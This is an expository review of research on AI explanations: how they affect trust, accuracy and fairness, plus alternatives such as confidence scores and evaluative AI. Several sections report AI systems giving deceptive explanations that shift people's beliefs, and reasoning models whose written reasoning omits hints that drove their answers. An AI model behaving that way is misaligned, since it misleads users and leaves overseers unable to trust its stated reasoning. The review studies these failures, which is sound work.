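Some participants got a fixed bonus of 50 cents, and others got a dollar if the borrower repaid. The second group was more eager to see predictions but 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid explanations, according to Altiorem's summary of the study, *Preference for explainable AI*. This gap in avoidance almost vanished when the researchers replaced the borrowers' race and gender with arbitrary details. Chan therefore thinks these participants didn't want to learn that the AI had rated someone lower for being a woman or not being white, because that would have made a profitable recommendation harder to follow. Participants who did learn this were 7.4 percentage points more likely to treat the borrowers equally.

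None of this shows that avoiding explanations made decisions less accurate. The AI's recommendation was the profitable one, and people who overrode it seem to have done so because it was unfair. But explanations help less in practice when many people don't open them. If an explanation raises accuracy by 6 points when everyone sees it, and only 45% of people open it, the average gain is about 2.7 points, assuming those who open it benefit as much as the others would have.

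In Chan's second experiment, which was about accuracy, an AI had labelled a loan high-risk, and the borrower hadn't worked for two years. Participants said how much they would pay to learn whether the employment gap was the reason for the label. They then learned, for free, that the borrower had spent those years earning a professional certificate. This should have made the explanation more valuable, because they now had grounds to disregard the label if it was based on the gap, but not if it was based on something else. Yet the amount they were willing to pay fell by 25.6%. It rose only when the researchers took them through this reasoning, in which case it increased by 23.7%. So people may turn down a useful explanation because they don't realise how they could use it.

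People who open an explanation may still not think about its content, and may respond instead to the fact that one was given. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) cites Gajos and Mamykina (2022) as finding that people often don't engage with an explanation's content unless something forces them to. In a 1978 experiment, the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues asked people at a photocopier to let someone go ahead of them. People agreed to a small favour far more often if the request included an empty reason ("because I have to make copies") than if it included none, but the empty reason made no difference when the favour was large.

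Empty explanations also seemed to produce about as much trust as real ones in a study of meal-recommendation software by Eiband and colleagues (2019), though only 30 people took part. The hotel-review experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed is better evidence because it measured decisions. In that experiment, highlighting random words helped almost as much as highlighting the influential ones.

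### Confidence without information

A convincing explanation is evidence for an answer only if right answers get convincing explanations more often than wrong ones do. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time, and it produces a convincing explanation for 95% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones. The chance that an answer with a convincing explanation is right is

(0.8 × 0.95) / (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.90) ≈ 81%.

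Someone who was 80% sure of the answer should therefore become 81% sure. If they become 95% sure, the explanation has persuaded them even though it gave them little information.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked people to estimate how likely a language model's answers were to be right. In one set of experiments, 179 people saw some answers with long explanations, some with short ones and some with only a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". With GPT-3.5, the typical lengths were 115, 34 and 9 words. People were more confident in answers that had longer explanations.

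Long explanations didn't make people better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Given one right and one wrong answer, people rated the right one as more likely to be correct 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with no reasons, when guessing would give 50%. These figures are low partly because the researchers deliberately varied the stated confidence, so "I am sure" could accompany an answer that the model had rated as doubtful. With the models' ordinary explanations, the figure was 59–60%. The models' internal probabilities were higher for the right answer 75–78% of the time, so they contained useful information about reliability that the explanations didn't convey.

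In the multiple-choice experiments, people also chose their own answers, which matched the model's 82% of the time. When the answers differed, people were right 33% of the time and the model 39%. Steyvers and colleagues found that when an explanation's wording matched the model's internal confidence, people could better judge whether the model was right, but their own answers were no more accurate. Most of them knew little about the subjects, and correctly rejecting the model's answer still left three options to choose from.

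Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, tested a kind of explanation that had scored between 4.0 and 4.8 out of 5 for qualities such as plausibility and coherence. Two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, wrote explanations of how a program had forecast a French household's weekly electricity use. The same models also acted as the readers, so the results are at best a hint about how people would behave.

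In one test, the models judged the size of the error in each forecast. They were right 45.0% of the time without an explanation, 47.9% with the matching explanation and 45.8% with a mismatched one, written for a different week. None of these differences was significant. Their average confidence, out of 5, was 3.81 without an explanation, 3.95 with the matching one and 3.90 with the mismatched one. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the presence of text raises confidence regardless of its content. This is a little too strong, because the rise with mismatched explanations just missed significance (p = 0.051) and, in a similar test, adding explanations to the figures they were based on did not significantly raise confidence.

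### Convincing reasons for false claims

Danry and colleagues tested how explanations affect people's beliefs, with 1,192 participants. About half rated news headlines and the rest rated trivia, on a scale from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). They then saw an AI's verdict, which was wrong about half the time, and could revise their rating. Some participants saw only "This is true" or "This is false", and others also saw reasons.

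Wrong verdicts without reasons raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding wrong reasons raised belief in false headlines by a further 0.32 points (p = 0.009) and lowered belief in true ones by a further 0.72 (p = 0.0001). The comparison appears to be with people who saw correct verdicts, so some of the added effect may come from good reasons making correct verdicts more convincing. Danry and colleagues selected the best of the reasons the language model GPT-3 produced, so its typical output would probably have been less persuasive. Newer models may well be more persuasive.

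They also report that deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs more than honest ones did, and suggest that novelty may be the cause, as it is with fake news. A simpler possibility is that people who already doubt a false headline can't become much more doubtful after an honest explanation, whereas a deceptive one can shift them a long way towards believing it.

People believed a false headline less when the AI's reasons for calling it true didn't support that conclusion than when the reasons did (by 0.35 points, p = 0.02). One explanation with this kind of flaw said that a headline about the broadcaster Newsmax's plans to expand was true because Newsmax had supported Donald Trump and hired his former campaign manager. Both reasons could be true without Newsmax planning to expand. Flawed logic had no clear effect for true headlines. People who said they knew more about a false headline's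 topic believed it slightly more after a deceptive explanation, though self-reported knowledge is a poor measure of expertise.

### Overriding the wrong advice

Explanations can also make people distrust advice for reasons largely unrelated to whether it is right. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022) asked people to work out someone's occupation from a short biography. Participants saw an AI's recommendation, with the words that had influenced it highlighted. When the highlighted words were about gender, such as "she" or "her", people thought the AI was less fair and overrode it more often. But they overrode right recommendations as well as wrong ones, so they were no more accurate.

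The highlighting gave people true and important information about the AI, but it didn't show them the occupation of the woman in the biography. An AI that relies on gender may still predict her occupation correctly. When the highlighted words seemed relevant to the job, people followed the AI more readily, including when it made mistakes that fitted gender stereotypes. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl conclude that such explanations do not reliably make decisions fairer.

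*The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) reports that explanations helped people recognise that a model was unfair when it used gender directly, yet their own decisions treated men and women less equally. When the model used a proxy for gender instead, explanations didn't change how fair people thought the model was.

In an experiment on parole decisions, however, *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) found that explanations about fairness slightly improved people's performance. The researchers had balanced the explanations so that nobody could do better just by following them. The explanations had no significant effect on people's tendency to defer to the AI.

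### Plausibility as a standard

Many researchers judge an explanation method by how plausible its explanations are. They often measure plausibility by comparing the AI's explanation with an expert's. For example, they may calculate how much a heat map overlaps with the area a radiologist has outlined. Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2023), in *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?*, cite a review of papers proposing new methods. Of the 181 papers that included a quantitative test, 62 measured plausibility, more than measured any other property. Jin and colleagues argue that researchers should stop using plausibility as a standard.

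In one example, a model is 90% accurate, and a more plausible kind of explanation makes doctors accept its predictions in another 5% of cases. If those predictions are as likely to be wrong as any others, doctors accept wrong predictions in an extra 0.1 × 5% = 0.5% of cases. The example leaves out that they also accept right predictions in an extra 4.5% of cases. If the decision is yes-or-no, their accuracy therefore rises by 4 points. The explanation is more likely to do harm if the doctors are good at rejecting wrong predictions, because the extra predictions they accept would then be mostly wrong.

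Jin and colleagues have a stronger argument that doesn't depend on averages. People want explanations partly to find out when an AI has made a mistake or learned the wrong pattern, and choosing the method with the most plausible explanations tends to hide both. If a skin classifier relied on purple ink, a heat map that highlighted the mole would still look best to a dermatologist. Plausibility is a better sign when developers have trained the model itself to use the features experts use, as Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues did with their melanoma classifier.

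Plausible reasons for a wrong conclusion can be logically valid, although Jin and colleagues say they never are. A valid argument can still have a false conclusion if one of its premises is plausible but false. Good evidence can also support a wrong conclusion, as when a harmless mole really is asymmetrical. Even an excellent explanation method will therefore sometimes give plausible reasons for wrong answers, but developers can reasonably ask that it do so less often than for right answers.

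### Reasons that fit the answer but not its cause

An explanation can match a system's outputs and still be wrong about what caused them. Suppose a lender's system rejects everyone from one ethnic group, and nearly all of that group live in two postcodes where few other people live. The rule "reject applicants from these two postcodes" would correctly predict almost all of the system's decisions, even if the system never used postcodes. Someone would have to test the exceptions, such as members of the group who live elsewhere, to discover that the system wasn't using postcodes.

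Explanations are especially easy to fit to an answer when a language model writes them after the answer is chosen. In the headline experiment, GPT-3 gave reasons why a headline was true or why the same headline was false, depending on whether the researchers' prompt began "This is TRUE because" or "This is FALSE because". Steyvers and colleagues took the model's most likely answer to each multiple-choice question, then prompted it again for an explanation. A model prompted in this way only has to write text that supports the given answer, and it can usually do that even when the answer is wrong. Its explanation may also include considerations that played no part in choosing the answer.

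Reasoning models write out their reasoning before they answer, but that reasoning may not mention what influenced the answer. Turpin and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested this in earlier models that reasoned step by step when prompted. They rearranged the examples in a prompt so that the right answer was always option A, or suggested a wrong answer in the question. These changes lowered accuracy by as much as 36 points, and the models' explanations hardly ever mentioned them.

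Anthropic researchers ran a similar test on reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave each model a question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor thought the answer was C. If the model switched to C when given the hint, the hint had probably influenced it. In such cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint only 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint also tended to be longer, which could mislead people who take length as a sign of quality.

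Both models date from early 2025, so the rates may be different for current ones. Stated reasoning can still be useful. For example, a mention of a professor's opinion tells a reader where the answer may have come from. But a reader can't rule out such an influence just because the reasoning doesn't mention it.

### Unfaithful explanations and wrong answers

An explanation can misstate the reasons for a correct answer or accurately describe how a program reached a wrong one. In their last experiment, Lukassen and colleagues gave the forecasting program false figures for past electricity use, too low for the cold months and too high for the warm ones. Its forecasts were wrong but consistent with those figures, and the explanations accurately described how it had used them.

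The language models then had to say whether each forecast was reliable. They caught 30% of the unreliable forecasts without explanations and 15% with them (p = 0.0003). When the figures were genuine, they accepted 95.0% of the forecasts without explanations and 98.3% with them. Explanations therefore raised acceptance of good forecasts by about 3 points and of bad ones by 15, which cut the gap between the two acceptance rates from 25 points to about 13. The explanations described the program's calculation accurately, but they seem to have made the false figures look more normal. A warning that the figures were unusual for the season might have helped more, and Lukassen and colleagues suggest showing one separately, before the explanation.

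An unfaithful explanation can still show that an answer is correct if people can check it, which is why Fok and Weld think faithfulness matters little. For example, a model might take the answer to a maths problem from a hint and then write a valid proof that doesn't mention the hint. People can still confirm the answer by checking the proof.

Faithfulness matters more when people can't check the AI's answer and have to combine it with something only they know. In Chan's second experiment, participants knew that the borrower had spent two years earning a certificate, and needed to know whether the AI had counted those years against the borrower. If the explanation cited those years but the AI had actually relied on unpaid debts, participants would disregard a warning they should have heeded. This is a difficulty for Fok and Weld's theory, because a faithful explanation could help participants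 decide how much weight to give the prediction even though nobody can verify in advance that a borrower will default.

### How much of the harm comes from explanations

Wrong AI advice misleads people even without an explanation. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 people. The questions were about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle, and were chosen because the AI model nearly always got them wrong. When no money was at stake, people were right 27.5% of the time without AI and 9.2% with it.

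The AI's answers also made people much less willing to admit ignorance. In one experiment, people without AI declined to answer 35% of the questions, while those who automatically saw the AI's answers declined 1%. In another, average confidence rose from 29.6 to 75.9 on a 100-point scale. When people saw the AI's answers, small payments for right answers and penalties for wrong ones raised accuracy from 7.2% to 14.3%, still well below the 27.1% that people achieved without AI or payments.

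Explanations shouldn't be blamed for this. The AI's answers were only a sentence or two long. Some included a supporting detail, such as that a crocodile figurehead suited a film's Egyptian setting, but Marcoccia and colleagues didn't compare answers with and without such details. By the researchers' scoring, one or perhaps two of the 18 prepared answers were acceptable, so a person who copied the AI every time would have got about 6% to 11% right. In the three experiments that reported accuracy, people with AI and no money at stake got between 7% and 11% right. This suggests that they were already copying most of the AI's answers, so the details probably did little to increase copying.

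Both the headline experiment and the skin experiment with lay people compare wrong advice with and without an explanation, so they give an idea of how much harm the explanation adds.

| Outcome when the AI was wrong | Effect of the advice alone | Added by the explanation | Explanation's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in false headlines (5-point scale) | +0.71 | +0.32 | 31% |
| Belief in true headlines (5-point scale) | −1.72 | −0.72 | 30% |
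| Lay people's accuracy on moles (percentage points) | −14.6 | −6.5 | 31% |

The shares are calculated from the reported effects. Their close agreement is probably a coincidence, because the skin experiment compares people with AI to people without it, the headline experiment seems to compare wrong verdicts with correct ones, and all the estimates are uncertain. In each row, though, the wrong advice did about twice as much harm as the explanation added. Removing the explanations would leave most of the harm, while a more accurate AI would cause both kinds of harm less often.

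## Other ways to help people use AI advice well

Designers can try to help people tell good AI advice from bad without providing explanations. If another kind of help leads to correct decisions, explanations aren't necessary for those decisions.

### A track record

The simplest alternative is to tell people how often the system is right. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, tested this with 1,994 people. Participants predicted whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to see their date again, then saw a model's prediction and could change their answer. Everyone saw the same predictions, but the researchers told each participant that the model's accuracy was 60%, 70%, 90% or 95%, or gave no figure. According to Buijsman's figures, agreement with the model was only 6 points higher when the stated accuracy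 was 95% than when it was 60%.

Halfway through, participants learned that the model had been right on 80% of the cases so far. After that, the stated accuracy mattered even less, accounting for 1.4% of the variation in how often people switched to the model's answer when they had disagreed with it, down from 6.1% before the feedback. In another experiment, participants saw the model get only 11 of 20 cases right, and then it made no significant difference whether its stated accuracy was 60% or 90%. That is reasonable, because a model that is right 90% of the time would almost never do so badly.

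Yin and colleagues measured how often people followed the model, not whether their decisions improved. A system's track record can help people choose between its judgment and their own, but a doctor can't use it to tell which labels to doubt. In the formula for accuracy, a track record would mostly raise or lower f and w together, the rates at which people follow right and wrong advice.

### A confidence score for each case

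A confidence score can vary from case to case. Suppose a classifier labels moles, giving half its labels a score of 95% and the rest 65%, and these scores are accurate, so it is right 80% of the time overall. A doctor who is right about 75% of the moles in each half can follow the high-confidence labels and use their own judgment on the rest. Without any explanation, they will be right (95 + 75) / 2 = 85% of the time, which is better than either could do alone. But if the doctor is right about only 60% of the moles with 65% scores, they would do best to copy every label. Confidence scores are most useful when people and the system tend to make mistakes on different cases.

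There is mixed evidence that showing people the AI's probability for each option helps them more than written explanations do. In the visual puzzle experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, people who saw these probabilities corrected 37.5% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 16.2% for people who saw written explanations. But the difference across all four kinds of AI help was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.055), and the two groups had different puzzles and advice from different models. People who saw probabilities also accepted fewer of the AI's right answers (75.8% vs. 84.2%), so their overall accuracy was only 3.5 percentage points higher.

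On the LSAT questions, explanations worked better than probabilities. People who saw probabilities corrected 35.0% of the AI's wrong answers, fewer than people who saw explanations. They accepted 55.0% of its right answers, fewer even than people who saw the answer alone.

A system can also show uncertainty by listing several likely answers. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) reports that Cresswell and colleagues (2024) found such lists made people more accurate at classifying images.

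### Reporting the score in fewer categories

People may give a confidence score too much or too little weight. To correct for this, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, propose hiding part of the score. Suppose an AI puts the chance that an applicant will repay a loan at 58%, and the loan officer knows nothing that the AI doesn't. If a bad loan costs the bank as much as a good one earns, the officer should approve the loan. But an officer who gives too much weight to a bad impression of the application might refuse at 58% and approve only at 80%. If the system reports only that the score is above 50%, the officer can't tell 58% from 80% and may approve in both cases.

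Dreyfuss and Hoong prove that someone who weighs the evidence perfectly does best with the full score. They also prove that for anyone who doesn't, some two-category report is better, provided the designer knows what that person thinks of the case. Designers usually don't know this, so the paper recommends a cut-off based only on costs. If p is the AI's estimate of the chance of repayment, approving the loan is worthwhile on average when

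p × (gain from a good loan) ≥ (1 − p) × (cost of a bad loan).

The cut-off is 50% when the gain and the cost are equal, and 75% when a bad loan costs three times what a good one earns. The paper shows that this cut-off is close to the best one if small changes to it would hardly affect who follows the advice, and if those who do see much the same mix of cases as everyone else.

To test the method, Dreyfuss and Hoong recruited 149 American loan specialists with an average of 12 years' experience. Each specialist decided on 50 real applications, ten with each kind of help. Correct approvals and correct refusals earned the same bonus, so the recommended cut-off was 50%.

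| What the specialists saw besides the application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 68% |
| The AI's full score | 70% |
| Whether the score was above 30% | 69% |
| Whether the score was above 50% | 74% |
| Whether the score was above 70% | 67% |

The 50% cut-off was significantly better than the full score, and specialists decided about 7% faster with it. Simplicity alone can't explain the gain, because the other two cut-offs were just as simple and didn't help. The specialists reached 74% without any explanations from the AI, which is a clear counterexample to the claim that AI advice improves decisions only if it comes with explanations. Explanations might have helped them more, but this wasn't tested because no group received any.

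The task suited the method, however. The AI had all the information the specialists had and would have been right 82% of the time by itself, so the specialists gained by deferring to it. An officer who had interviewed the applicant might need to know whether the score was 51% or 99% before overruling the AI. Dreyfuss and Hoong also report that Agarwal and colleagues (2025) found no benefit from a similar method when members of the public checked facts. When the specialists could choose their own help, only 45 of the 149 chose a two-category report, while 69 chose the full score.

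### Asking for the person's judgment first

Another approach is to change when people see the advice. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) discusses an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues (2021) in which people looked at photographs of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. Some saw the AI's suggestion immediately. Others had to answer first, click to see it, or wait 30 seconds.

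When the AI had picked the wrong ingredient, people who saw its suggestion immediately found the right one only 8% of the time, compared with 27% for people with the delays and 49% for people without AI. So the delays prevented some of the harm from bad advice. Over all the meals, people found the right ingredient 57% of the time with the delays and 56% when they saw the suggestion immediately. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, which implies that the delays lowered accuracy by roughly 5 points when it was right. Both AI groups also saw explanations, so the experiment didn't test whether a delay can replace them.

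Xu and colleagues tested lay people on photographs of moles and physicians on photographs of a wider range of skin conditions. Some participants made their own diagnosis before they saw the classifier's label. Others saw the label first, then reconsidered with it hidden. The order made almost no difference to final accuracy for lay people (p = 0.65) or physicians (p = 0.57), but it may have affected how much they deferred to the classifier. Among lay people, the share who were right only when the classifier was right was 8.4 points higher if they saw the label first, though this was not significant. Among physicians given written reasons, it was 19 points higher. Xu and colleagues call this "clear evidence" for asking people first, which is too strong because final accuracy was almost the same and each person saw only two or three wrong labels.

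People who commit to an answer before seeing the AI's advice may also become too reluctant to change it. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) cites two studies in which radiologists who answered first used the AI's advice less, even though the AI was more accurate than they were.

### Evidence without a recommendation

Miller thinks that delaying a recommendation doesn't go far enough. He imagines two friends with good judgment, Bluster and Prudence. Bluster tells you what to do and then gives reasons. Prudence asks what you are considering and tells you what counts for and against it. Miller argues that most AI systems that explain their advice are like Bluster, and that a delay only makes Bluster pause before speaking. He proposes "evaluative AI", which would behave like Prudence.

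In Miller's main argument, a doctor given a recommendation has to judge whether the AI's reasoning is sound as well as what is wrong with the patient. Experts usually think of a few likely answers and then look for evidence about each. Miller cites Rudolph's (2003) study of trainee anaesthetists, in which those who fixed on one diagnosis did badly and those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better. The best trainees settled on a diagnosis early and then looked for evidence against it. A system that defends its own recommendation gives people little help in finding evidence against it.

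In Miller's example, a doctor has a picture of a skin lesion that could be any of seven conditions. The system highlights three likely ones, and the doctor asks about basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer. The system lists the evidence for it (the lesion's colour, scarring, bleeding and position on the back) and the evidence against it (the lesion's asymmetry, itchiness and recent change of colour). The doctor can then ask about the other conditions. But the shortlist is still a kind of advice, and if it omits the right diagnosis, the doctor may never ask about it.

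Le and colleagues built a system like this using the "weight of evidence", which measures how strongly a feature x supports a hypothesis h:

weight = log [P(x if h is true) / P(x if h is false)].

At the clinic in the earlier example, 24 of 30 melanomas (80%) and 16 of 70 harmless moles (about 23%) had ragged borders. Ragged borders were therefore 3.5 times as common among melanomas as among harmless moles. The lay people in the skin experiment didn't have this kind of information about asymmetry.

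In the experiment, 302 people judged whether houses had sold for a low, medium or high price. One group saw the AI's recommendation and the evidence about that price, while another saw the evidence about all three prices and no recommendation. The second group made better probability estimates. Their average Brier score, the average squared error of the estimates, was 0.267, compared with 0.290 for the first group (p = 0.016). When the AI was wrong, they gave the same answer as it in 53% of cases, compared with 74% for the first group. But when the AI was right, they gave a different answer in 24% of cases, compared with 18%.

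The AI was wrong about half of the houses, which favoured the group without recommendations. If people behaved the same way with a more accurate AI, the method would prevent fewer errors and cause more. By these figures, it would lower accuracy once the AI was right more than about 76% of the time. That threshold would be lower if some of the people who avoided the AI's wrong answer chose another wrong one. The evidence also misled people in a follow-up in which they explained their choices. Everyone who saw the evidence for all three prices got one house wrong because the evidence favoured the wrong price.

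Kornowicz got less encouraging results from 375 people in Germany, who estimated the chance that someone earned more than the median income. The average Brier score (lower is better) was 0.200 without AI, 0.173 with only the AI's estimate, and 0.230 when people could click to see evidence for and against. Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25. The differences among the five groups were not significant, but they don't suggest that evaluative AI helped. Only 63% of the people who could open the evidence did so in every round. Miller had warned that people who ignore explanations might ignore evidence too.

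In the newest test, *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), 290 people judged whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme. Accuracy did not differ significantly between people with no AI, with recommendations, or with evidence and no recommendation. The researchers were more interested in how much evidence people required before saying yes, which can matter even when accuracy is the same. Suppose half of the suspects in an investigation are guilty. An analyst who identifies 60% of the guilty and accuses 20% of the innocent is right 70% of the time. An analyst who requires less evidence might identify 80% of the guilty and accuse 40% of the innocent. The second analyst is also right 70% of the time but makes twice as many false accusations.

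Benk and Miller found that recommendations made people require less evidence before saying yes, especially when the recommendations came with explanations. The paper calls this shift a "hidden bias", but people without AI were strongly inclined to say no, so the shift may have made decisions more balanced. Whether it is harmful depends on whether a wrong yes is worse than a wrong no. People who saw evidence without a recommendation required about as much evidence as people without AI, but they were the slowest, at 48.5 seconds per decision compared with 28.9 for people who saw only a recommendation.

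### Whether evaluative AI replaces explanation

Evaluative AI gives reasons that bear on the answer but no advice, so it counts as explanation only if an explanation doesn't have to accompany advice and justify it. Otherwise, it replaces explanation. Miller counts it as explanation, writing that "evaluative AI is explainable AI". The technology supports this view, because Kornowicz produced the evidence with SHAP, a standard method for feature-importance explanations, and sorted the features into those that raised the estimate and those that lowered it.

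On the narrow definition, the better estimates in the house-price experiment are evidence that people can do without explanations, but on the broad definition they are evidence for a different kind of explanation, one that covers every option instead of defending a single answer. The experiment with loan specialists is a better test of whether explanations are necessary, because "above 50%" gives no reasons and so is not an explanation on either definition.

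### Leaving the decision to the system

If a system is clearly more accurate than the people it advises, letting it decide may be the simplest way to get more correct decisions. Even with the best cut-off, the loan specialists were 8 points less accurate than the AI alone.

A system can also decide the cases it is surest of and leave the rest to people. In the puzzle experiment, accuracy would have risen from 60.5% to 69.5% if the AI's answer had stood whenever its first choice was far enough ahead of its second, and the person's answer had stood otherwise. The final answer would have matched the AI's in 95.0% of the cases where the AI was right, up from 75.8%, but people would have corrected 31.2% of its mistakes, down from 37.5%. These figures come from a later calculation using existing answers, so the approach still needs a test with new people. It would also fail if the AI were often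 confident and wrong.

Automation means losing those corrections, along with anything that people know and the system doesn't. Dreyfuss and Hoong note that the fashion retailer Zalando keeps people involved in setting prices for this reason. In lending, the obstacles to automation are largely legal. American lenders often let algorithms decide on credit cards and car loans with little supervision, but people still make the final decision on mortgages. A lender that can't give a reason for a refusal is in a weak position if the applicant alleges discrimination. Wells Fargo, which faces such a lawsuit over its credit-scoring algorithm, says in its defence that the algorithm only sorts applications for its staff.

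Keeping a person in the process for legal reasons doesn't make decisions more accurate, and it adds little protection if that person approves whatever the system recommends. But removing them doesn't end the demand for explanations. If a lender fully automates its loan decisions, the loan officer no longer needs an explanation, but applicants in Europe then have a stronger claim to one because the GDPR's rules on purely automated decisions clearly apply.
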